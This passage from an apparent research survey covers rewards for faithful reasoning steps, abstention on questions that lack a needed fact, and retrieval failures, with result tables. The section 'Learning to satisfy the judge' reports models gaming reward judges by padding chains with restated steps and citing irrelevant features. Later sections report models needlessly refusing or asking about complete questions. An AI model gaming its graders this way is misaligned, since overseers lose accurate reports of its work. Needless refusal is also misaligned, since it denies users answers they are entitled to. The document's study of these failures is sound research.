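| 1.7B, answer and step rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B, none | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, answer and step rewards | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
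| 8B, none | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, answer and step rewards | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model gave better answers, but its faithfulness fell by about four points. The step reward more than reversed that drop and slightly improved the answers.

The larger models changed much less. For the 4B model, the answer reward alone slightly increased faithfulness, so it doesn't always reduce it, and the step reward added at most one more point. For the 8B model, the step reward raised faithfulness two to three points above the result with the answer reward alone, but only about one point above its level before training. Pham and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so differences this small may not be reliable.

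### FaithRL: cutting the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, combine sentence rewards with a second attempt from the point where the reasoning went wrong. Their method, FaithRL, is for small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text. Training on each question has three steps:

1. The model writes eight responses, and HHEM-2.1, a detector of unsupported statements, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the text.
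2. At the first unsupported sentence, the procedure cuts the reasoning and the model continues from the sentences before it. If every sentence passes, the model writes a new response from scratch, so there are always 16 in total.
3. If the answer is wrong, every token receives −1. If it is right, the answer receives +1, and each sentence of the reasoning receives +1 if the detector accepts it and −1 if it doesn't, minus penalties for repetition.

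In the example about George Mills, the invented move to Greenwich would receive −1 and the two supported statements +1. The model would also try again from the statement that he was born in Deptford.

The second attempt helps training to locate the mistake. Suppose the original response ends in a wrong answer and scores −1, while the new continuation is fully supported, reaches the right answer and scores +1. The shared opening receives the average:

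$$\frac{-1 + 1}{2} = 0$$

Training then discourages the original continuation and encourages the new one, without penalising the opening they have in common.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the new version scored higher than the original 83% of the time. But about 61% of the new versions still contained an unsupported statement, compared with 88% of the originals.

### FaithRL's results

Nie and colleagues tested FaithRL on five question sets. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that Qwen3-32B judged supported by the text, and the second is answer F1.

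| Model | Before training | GRPO with answer reward | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL did best in every case, but the version that rewarded only the answer was probably a weak baseline. Answer-only training lowered the DeepSeek model's F1 by six points, even though it was meant to make answers more accurate. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1,805 tokens per sample during this training, compared with 231 with FaithRL. The limit was 2,048, so some of the answer-only responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

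FaithRL also penalises repeated phrases, which the baseline does not. Without this penalty, the DeepSeek model's scores fell to 74.1 and 54.7, so part of FaithRL's advantage comes from preventing repetition.

The second attempts mattered even more. Without them, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were supported, about the same as before training. In this experiment, rewarding individual sentences did little to make the answers more faithful unless the model also saw a better continuation.

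The reasoning itself became more faithful. On questions about news articles, Qwen3-32B classified 21.0% of the sentences in the DeepSeek model's correct responses as unfaithful before training and 7.5% afterwards. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.4%. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 75.6% to 85.8%, while training with the answer reward alone raised it to 79.2%. This suggests the training can also help with word problems, where the question is the only source.

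Nie and colleagues also tried to show that unfaithful steps are harmful even when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false statements in such responses, and the DeepSeek model answered 59.5% of them unfaithfully. However, they told GPT-5.2 to make the questions misleading and kept the hardest of five for each case. They also did not test similar questions based on faithful statements, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much harm these steps normally do.

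A different method with the same name, from *FaithRL* (2026), likewise rewards individual steps and increased the share of steps that the evidence supports.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

When a model's reward depends on a judge, training can teach the model to earn higher scores without reasoning more faithfully. The reward based on GRACE has this weakness because it uses the share of faithful steps. A chain with three faithful steps and one unfaithful step scores 0.75. Adding six steps that only restate the text raises the score to 0.9 without correcting the error.

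*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of padding in mathematics training, along with the opposite trick of putting the whole solution into one step. Pham and colleagues don't report whether their models changed the number of steps they wrote. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for medical questions, avoids averaging by withholding the reward for a correct answer unless each claim is supported by its own citations.

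Nie and colleagues observed padding during their own training. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, the model kept restating who had directed each film but never compared the directors' birth dates. The detector had nothing to flag because the repeated statements were true.

To discourage this, FaithRL compares each supported sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the sentence loses 0.2 of its reward for each time the model has returned to that earlier sentence, down to zero. Removing the penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's average scores by only one or two points.

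Researchers usually can't measure exactly how far a judge's scores depart from true faithfulness. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) therefore built a task where a program can calculate the difference. A model explains why a security policy allows or blocks a request by citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. The program determines which features settle the decision.

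One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. A four-billion-parameter model learned to exploit this, citing eight features in one explanation when three would have been enough. The checker's score reached 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure raised true faithfulness to 0.871.

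The answer-only reward also did no better than chance at identifying the more faithful of two explanations. The model soon got nearly every decision right, so all its responses received the same reward and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Training with a language model as judge did no harm in this task, where the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited and the program did the rest. Deciding whether a sentence follows from a long text is much harder, so this result doesn't show that such judges are safe for FaithRL or GRACE.

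### What separate judges can rule out

A common safeguard is to train with one judge and evaluate with another. If the model has learned to exploit a quirk of the first judge, the second may not share it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for answers to medical and science questions. One model graded the answers against a list of criteria during training, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grades.

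When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. But both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied. A judge of reasoning steps could easily make the same mistake when deciding whether a text supports a claim.

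Pham and colleagues evaluated their models with two larger judges, which makes it less likely that the models simply exploited flaws in the small Qwen3-4B judge. But the small judge was trained on labels that Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models agreed on, and the larger judges come from the same two families. If both families accept a certain kind of bad step, the reward and the evaluation will both miss it.

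Nie and colleagues used judges that were more independent of each other, with HHEM-2.1 providing the rewards and Qwen3-32B evaluating the results. They also had people check HHEM-2.1 on 200 responses, where it had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. Neither study had people check the trained models' reasoning, which would be the most direct test.

Even a panel of good judges can't make up for a criterion missing from the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models satisfied the listed criteria better after training with the stronger judge. But judges who compared the answers without the list preferred those from before training. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the answers had become less accurate and less concise.

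Scoring sentences one at a time has a similar gap, because a model can leave out a condition without stating anything false. For Kylar's glasses, it could write that a glass costs $5, that he buys 16, and that 16 × 5 = 80. Each sentence is correct, but the chain ignores the discount. A judge that reads the whole chain could flag the last step as a rule violation if it takes the discount into account. A sentence detector could easily accept all three sentences, and then only the reward for the final answer would reveal the error.

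*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) suggests looking for a judge's weaknesses before training starts. It tests the judge on empty responses, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct, to predict which of these responses a model will learn to use.

### ContextRL: choosing the text that supports an answer

Another option is to train the model on a task with known answers, so that no judge has to score its reasoning. In ContextRL, from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), the model receives a question, an answer and two very similar contexts, and has to pick the context that supports the answer. With Kylar's problem, for example, the model could be given the answer $64 and have to choose between the original problem and a copy that discounts only the 16th glass.

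Xu and colleagues built about 1,000 pairs from records of coding agents working on the same function in the same program, and 7,000 pairs of similar images, instead of using word problems. GPT-5.4 helped to filter the pairs, so the method still depends on a model's judgement, but the model being trained can't influence that judgement.

The method adds a second loss to ordinary GRPO training:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

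Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the right context minus its score for the wrong one, and $\sigma$ converts this difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when $\Delta$ is 2. Xu and colleagues cap $\Delta$ and give this loss a very small weight so that it doesn't overwhelm the main training.

The reported average gain over GRPO alone was 2.2 points on five tests of coding and long texts. That average seems to include one test twice, and including it once gives about 2.0. The gain on twelve image tests was 1.8 points. The improvements are small, but they appeared on every test for all four models.

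Other ways of using the same pairs did not work. When the researchers first fine-tuned a coding model to pick the right context and then trained it with GRPO, it solved only 6.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The model solved 28.0% with GRPO alone and 30.2% with ContextRL. Fine-tuning taught the model to choose contexts well, but it largely lost its ability to do the longer task. Simply rewarding correct choices during GRPO made almost no difference.

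ContextRL may make a model more sensitive to small differences in a text, but it doesn't check the model's reasoning. The model could still invent a fact there without penalty, as long as its answer was right.

### Rewarding gradual confidence

Gai and colleagues also avoid a judge, but their method mainly targets process faithfulness. During training, they cut each reasoning chain at six points from start to end and ask the model for its answer ten times at each point. The reward favours chains in which the share of correct answers rises gradually. If the share is already high at the start, the model probably settled on the answer before reasoning.

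The method multiplies the six shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, adds the results, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the reward. A chain that is correct at every point has a total of zero. A chain whose shares rise evenly from 0 to 1 has a total of −0.7, which increases its reward.

This method raised accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% on a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The share of reasoning chains with a logical flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Some of the accuracy gain came from giving partial credit to wrong responses that had the right answer at some point. When the researchers applied the method only to correct responses, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42.

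The method is less suited to misreadings. In a separate analysis of four other benchmarks, misreadings were only 1.1 to 2.2 times as common in chains where the model settled on an answer early as in other chains. A model that overlooks Kylar's discount could still reach $80 gradually, and a model that reads an easy question correctly could settle on the right answer at once.

Rewards for process faithfulness can also fail to improve it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for relying on the written reasoning produced no measurable improvement over an answer reward. A model could earn that reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever it said. Results also varied more between training runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, which is another reason to be cautious about the small gains from single runs on GRACE.

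## Training models to stop when the question lacks a needed fact

Fact lists and rewards for faithful steps both rely on the query containing enough information to answer it. When it doesn't, a model that answers anyway has to invent a condition, which is one of the three forms of factual drift.

### A word problem with its price deleted

Suppose Kylar's problem omits the $5 price. Every second glass still costs 60% of the full price, and he still buys 16 glasses. A model that has memorized the original problem might fill in the $5 and answer $64, but the query doesn't support that figure. A faithful response would point out that the price is missing, ask for it, or answer conditionally that the total is 12.8 times the full price of a glass (eight glasses at full price and eight at 60%). Asking or answering conditionally is usually more useful than refusing. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*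 similarly contrasts models that only reject a flawed query with models that seek the missing information.

Listing the facts in a query doesn't reveal this kind of gap. A Sticker for the shortened problem could correctly state the discount and the 16 glasses, and comparing it with the query would reveal no omission, because the price is missing from both. If the model assumed a price of $5 in both attempts, SIFT would accept the answer $64. If it assumed a different price in each attempt, SIFT would try to correct a list that contains no mistake.

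The further test is whether the listed conditions determine the answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define this formally. Let $F(P, Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that follow logically from the premises $P$. Removing the premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if

$$|F(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |F(P \setminus \{P_i\}, Q)| \neq 1$$

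The question has a single answer, $64, only when it includes the price. If the price is left out, a price of $5 gives $64 and a price of $10 gives $128, and both fit every remaining condition. Looking for two such cases is a practical way to apply the test.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues made 990 unanswerable questions in three ways. They generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). They paired 300 elementary word problems with the wrong questions, so that a description of Paco's cookies is followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. They also removed a necessary condition from 582 GSM8K problems and 58 MATH problems.

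GPT-4o judged how often models identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Tokens, complete problems | Tokens, incomplete problems | Abstained on incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
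| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Most reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question lacked a needed condition, but abstained less often than the other models. The exception was o1, which also did better than GPT-4o on the MATH problems (30.8% against 15.4%).

Most failures occurred even though the model had noticed the gap. In 95.5% of its GSM8K responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average at about the second step. It then kept rereading the question and trying out assumptions. Jang and colleagues found similar behavior in models that noticed a condition and then overrode it.

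Fan and colleagues conclude that current training encourages thorough reasoning but not stopping early, and they suspect the cause is reinforcement learning without adequate limits on length. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas, it wrote more and abstained less. This shows that a model can learn the behavior from another model's responses, but not that reinforcement learning created it.

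*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with versions tuned only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions had more trouble abstaining than answering, but the instruction-tuned versions on average did not. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 83 people, who recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

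### GRIL: practising with an incomplete problem

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to stop, wait for the missing fact and then solve the problem. They call the method Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning (GRIL).

To make an incomplete problem, a program deletes a random sentence that contains a number and isn't the question. A language model then judges whether the rest is still solvable. If it isn't, the program keeps the shortened problem together with the deleted sentence. Training uses equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, with up to four turns for each:

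1. The model either solves the problem or answers "insufficient information".
2. If it tries to solve an incomplete problem, the program replies that the answer is incorrect and gives no reward for that turn.
3. If it correctly answers "insufficient information", the program supplies the deleted sentence and the model solves the completed problem.
4. If it gives that answer to a complete problem, the program replies that nothing is missing and applies a penalty.

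With both base rewards set to 1, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{incomplete}} = 0.3 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7c, \qquad R_{\text{complete}} = c - 2u$$

Here $n$ is the number of turns before the model stops, $c$ is 1 if its final answer is correct, and $u$ is 1 if it made a needless request. A model that stops immediately and then solves the problem earns 1.0, but inventing one answer before stopping lowers this to 0.85. A needless request followed by a correct answer earns −1, so the reward discourages always claiming that something is missing. Qiu and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO was developed.

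In one problem, the task is to divide an unspecified integer by 3 and by 5 and add the two remainders. Before training, the model added up all the possible remainders and answered 15 in all four turns. After training, it answered that there was too little information. When given the missing fact, that the integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15, it correctly calculated 1 + 2 = 3.

GRIL's reward doesn't depend on whether the model asks for the right fact. The model only has to write "insufficient information", and the program always supplies exactly the sentence it needs. GRIL therefore trains models to stop and to use new information, but not necessarily to ask good questions.

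### How much GRIL adds to a prompt

Qiu and colleagues tested four small Qwen models on 865 GSM8K problems with a sentence deleted. Each cell shows the percentage of gaps the model detected, followed by the percentage of problems it solved after receiving the missing sentence.

| Model | Untrained | With a warning in the prompt | SFT | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 / 1.8 | 45.7 / 21.0 | 64.6 / 31.6 | 90.8 / 61.6 |
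| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 / 20.6 | 81.5 / 54.9 | 90.3 / 62.7 | 88.0 / 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 44.6 | 82.4 / 48.4 | 84.6 / 52.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 / 41.3 | 88.9 / 66.7 | 92.8 / 63.6 | 96.5 / 72.8 |

GRIL solved the most problems in every case, but a large part of the improvement in detection came from warning the model that information might be missing. For three of the four models, GRIL's detection rate was less than eight points higher than the rate with the warning alone. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRIL detected no more gaps than the warning did (80.4% against 80.8%), though it solved 49.3% of the problems instead of 43.8%.

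After supervised fine-tuning on dialogues written by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-3B detected slightly more missing facts than it did after training with GRIL, but it solved fewer problems correctly. GRIL's main advantage may therefore be that it also gives models practice in solving problems.

The tests also allowed up to four turns, so a model could detect a gap after learning that its first answer was wrong. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell the model that it's wrong. Qiu and colleagues also tested less helpful replies. When they mixed the missing fact with irrelevant chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate was 12.8% before GRIL and 47.2% after it.

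After GRIL training, accuracy on complete problems from GSM8K rose from 52.0% to 69.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 77.1% to 83.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Qiu and colleagues suggest that checking for gaps makes models read more carefully. But half of the training consisted of complete mathematics problems, and they didn't test a model trained only on those, so practice on complete problems could explain the gain.

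When training encouraged early stopping by reducing the reward for each delay, Qwen2.5-1.5B detected more missing facts (93.6% instead of 89.4%) but solved fewer problems (61.7% instead of 65.9%). These differences may not be reliable, because three experiments with apparently identical settings gave detection rates of 90.8%, 93.6% and 95.5%.

### Filling the gap from background knowledge

A model can also supply a missing fact without detecting that it has done so. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models to judge definitions from an international standard, 4,618 of which the researchers had falsified by deleting a phrase or replacing important words.

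The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The falsified version ended at "occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it, but its explanation restored the missing detail by describing a failure of the primary element. Similarly, a falsified definition of demand paging omitted that pages move to main storage. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted it, but its explanation said the pages are loaded "into main memory".

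Ejaz and colleagues found 78 cases where both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. They didn't report the number of opposite cases, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 96% of the falsified definitions with or without reasoning, so reasoning wasn't generally harmful. All six systems detected replaced words more often than deletions (83.2% versus 48.4% for Opus). Missing a deletion is understandable, since a definition can lose a phrase and still be broadly true, whereas a word problem missing a needed price has no numerical answer.

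A model can also reach a high detection rate by rejecting almost everything. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the falsified definitions, but also 83.7% of the correct ones, often for invented reasons. Opus missed the most errors, rejecting only 63.0% of the falsified definitions, but it rejected just 25.4% of the correct ones. The gap between its two rejection rates was the widest of the six, so it was arguably the best at telling correct definitions from falsified ones.

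### Judging sufficiency before solving

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model begins its response by checking whether the query contains enough information and labeling it answerable or unanswerable. It may start solving only if it chose "answerable". Training uses example responses first, then GRPO, which rewards a correct label and a response that matches it.

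The table compares this with the untrained models and with a prompt to check for missing information first. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| With the prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
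| With the prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

After training, both models almost always stopped once they had detected a missing fact. The Qwen model still missed more than a quarter of the missing facts, about as many as with the prompt. Training also lowered accuracy on complete questions by four to five points. If both kinds of error matter equally, the training is worthwhile when more than about 7% of questions lack a needed fact.

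Models that can already detect a missing fact may need little training to abstain. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a single problem about a 36-minute payphone call, with the opening rate deleted. They trained the model to respond without special instructions the way it did when told to abstain from unanswerable questions. After ten updates, correct abstention across mathematics, history and science rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% for the untrained model when given the instruction. The trained model also refused 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none before training. Training on the same problem with the rate restored brought no gain in abstention.

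### Asking too often

Even a low rate of false alarms matters if most questions are complete. The precision and recall that Qiu and colleagues report imply that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrongly flagged about 3.5% of complete problems after GRIL training, up from 2.2% before. If 50 of 1,000 questions lacked a needed fact, the trained model would, at these rates, correctly stop on 43 of them and needlessly stop on 33 complete questions, so more than two in five of its stops would be unnecessary.

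The mix of training problems affects this balance. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, reward a model with 1.0 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for abstaining. An openly stated assumption costs 0.3 and a silent invention 1.0. They trained Qwen3-8B with different shares of incomplete problems and scored its behaviour on other incomplete problems from 0 to 100:

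| Incomplete problems in training | Behaviour score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% |

A model that always abstained would score 50, so even the best result here doesn't show that the trained model had learned to ask regularly. In the main experiment, with more training, the 30% mix scored 51.7, only three points above a method that rewarded plain refusals, but it preserved more accuracy on GSM8K (91.5% compared with 88.0%).

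Whether to ask also depends on how easily the model could guess the missing detail and how much a wrong guess would matter. A model is unlikely to guess the price of Kylar's glasses correctly, but many everyday requests leave out details that have an obvious default. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant estimate how much an answer would improve the result and ask only if this outweighs the burden of the question. On a test of satisfying users' preferences, this assistant scored 56–59%, about six points more than one that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions scored 44% and asked about five times as many. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also found that a moderate number of questions helped agents with airline and retail tasks, while too many were counterproductive.

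Current agents often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, recorded 609 questions from models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 23% were unrelated to any requirement, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. Some of that 53% may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, but an agent that asks for a fact already in the query has probably misread it.

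## Retrieval: bringing in facts the question does not contain

When the user can't supply a missing fact, such as who won yesterday's election, the model needs to look it up rather than ask. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this by fetching documents, such as news reports, before the model answers. It also adds opportunities for misreading, because the model has to read both the question and the documents correctly.

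### From search query to answer

Suppose a user asks which body of water is near George Mills's birthplace, this time without supplying any text. RAG takes four steps:

1. **Forming a search query.** The simplest systems search with the user's own words. Search agents write their own queries and may search dozens of times. If the model takes "birthplace" to mean the place where Mills died, it looks up the wrong town.
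2. **Fetching passages.** A search system returns the passages that best match the query. It can miss the right one even when the query is good, or return one about a different George Mills.
3. **Adding them to the context.** The model receives the passages along with the question, and irrelevant ones can distract it.
4. **Answering.** The model can misread a correct passage or ignore it and answer from parametric knowledge.

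A misreading of the question in the first step is particularly hard to detect later. The passages may describe the wrong town accurately, and the model may quote them accurately, so only comparing the answer with the original question, not with the passages, would reveal the error.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels each failed answer by its earliest error. In a search error, flawed reasoning misdirects the query. In a retriever error, a sound query fails to return the evidence. In a reasoning error, the model has enough evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. The order matters because a misdirected query also leaves the evidence missing, so a study that records only whether the right page was retrieved will count some misread questions as retriever errors.

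The share of failures that start with the handling of the query varies between systems. In *FARSIQA* (2025), which answers questions about Islam, 9.0% of failures began when the system misunderstood the request while splitting it into searches. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), early processing of the query accounted for 12.0%. Errors in writing the final answer were much more common, at 54.9% in FARSIQA and 31.0% in FAIR-RAG. Some of these were also misreadings, since FARSIQA's model often answered a related question instead of the one the user asked.

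*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches by eight open models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most common root cause, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidate answers. Neglecting a constraint in the question was one of five others. In 45.9% of cases the decisive error came in the last third of the search, so an agent can go wrong even after starting with sound queries. The sample includes only failures that annotators could explain from the search record, so these percentages may not hold for all failed searches.

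Search agents often find the evidence they need and still answer wrongly. Every agent tested in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found more of the needed evidence than it turned into correct answers, with gaps of 4.6 to 14.0 points. The weakest step differs by model. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the wrong document in 21.4% of all its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.0%, but found the right page and still answered wrongly in 8.6%.

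Some models don't search at all. On questions about civic information, *CIVI* (2026) attributes 34.5% of failures to skipped searches and 37.6% to searches that missed the right source.

### Self-RAG: learning when to search

Early RAG systems fetched a fixed number of passages for every question, which could make answers worse. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that adding passages raised ChatGPT's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 29.3% to 50.8%, but lowered its accuracy in checking public health claims from 70.1% to 54.7%.

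Self-RAG trains a model to mark in its own output whether a search would help, whether each retrieved passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the response is on a scale from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 first supplied between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind of judgement. A smaller critic model learned to imitate them and then added judgements and passages to 150,000 training examples. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters learned from these examples by supervised fine-tuning, so they don't need the critic when they answer.

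After a search, the model writes a candidate sentence for each passage and ranks the candidates by

$$\text{score} = p + s_{\text{relevant}} + s_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{useful}}$$

where $p$ is the sentence's probability and each $s$ is the probability the model gives to the best possible grade.

The smaller Self-RAG model answered 54.9% of the questions about obscure subjects correctly. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers, but without the passages and judgements, scored 48.7% when it received passages at test time. On the public health claims, Self-RAG scored 72.4% and the Llama 2 model scored 64.3%. The gap in citation precision on long answers was much wider, at 66.9 against 5.0, but the Llama 2 model had never trained on passages.

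The same model writes the answer and grades it, so a misreading can affect both steps. If the model misreads "birthplace" as the place of death, it will probably mark a passage about Mills's death as relevant and its own sentence based on that passage as supported.

### Missing evidence or unused evidence?

When a RAG system answers wrongly, better search will help only if the passages lacked the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate this case from failures to use good passages. They define context as sufficient if the passages support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming Ali's country, since Texas also has a Paris. Adding a sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it indicates that Ali's Paris is in France.

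This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a live system can use it, but a passage that gives a false answer also counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question-passage pairs by hand, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers. The model declined to answer in the remaining cases.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong |
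|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 34.6 |

These percentages imply that 19 of Claude's 21 wrong answers came from insufficient passages, compared with 21 of 30 for Gemini and 8 of 16 for GPT-4o. Better search could therefore have prevented most of Claude's errors but only about half of GPT-4o's. All these models date from 2024, and the counts are small.

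For a larger test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose labels had matched human labels 93% of the time, labelled the passages as sufficient or insufficient. The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, which contains questions whose answers change over time. GPT-4o answered 71.9% to 89.1% of questions correctly with sufficient passages, depending on the dataset, and 44.1% to 61.4% with insufficient ones. Some of the correct answers given with insufficient passages came wholly or partly from what the model had learned in training, and some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right.

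A system that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%, but it did not help Gemma on MuSiQue.

Fine-tuning worked badly. The researchers changed the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of the training examples, all of which had passages with too little information to answer the question. On MuSiQue, the share of questions Mistral 7B declined to answer then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Many of the other training examples probably also had insufficient passages but kept their normal answers, which would have taught the model to guess.

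### MedAgent-R1: no credit for an unsupported answer

Reinforcement learning can make a search agent more accurate while making its use of evidence worse. *MedAgent-R1*, from August 2026, shows this with medical questions and proposes a remedy. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. It then writes a summary in which every claim cites a numbered search result, and finally gives its answer.

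The agent first learns from 38,000 examples by supervised fine-tuning. GRPO then uses the reward

$$R = a \cdot \mathbb{1}[f > 0] + 0.2v + 0.5f - 0.1\min(T/8,\,1)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, $v$ is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and $T$ is the number of searches. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $f$ is the average score. Otherwise, $f$ is −0.5 and a right answer gets no credit.

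Suppose the agent makes three relevant searches and its supported claims average 0.9:

| Answer | Claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All supported | 1.61 |
| Wrong | All supported | 0.61 |
| Right | One unsupported | −0.09 |

A wrong answer with good citations thus scores higher than a right answer with one bad claim. This strongly encourages proper citation but does little to prevent misread questions. The term $v$ compares the search results with the agent's query, and $f$ compares the claims with the search results. Only $a$ depends on the user's question, so an agent that looks up the wrong thing and reports it accurately still scores 0.61.

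The researchers measured average accuracy on four medical tests. On 800 of the questions, they also used GPT-5.5 to judge what share of claims were not supported by their own citations, and how well the claims matched a list compiled by physicians (an F1 score).

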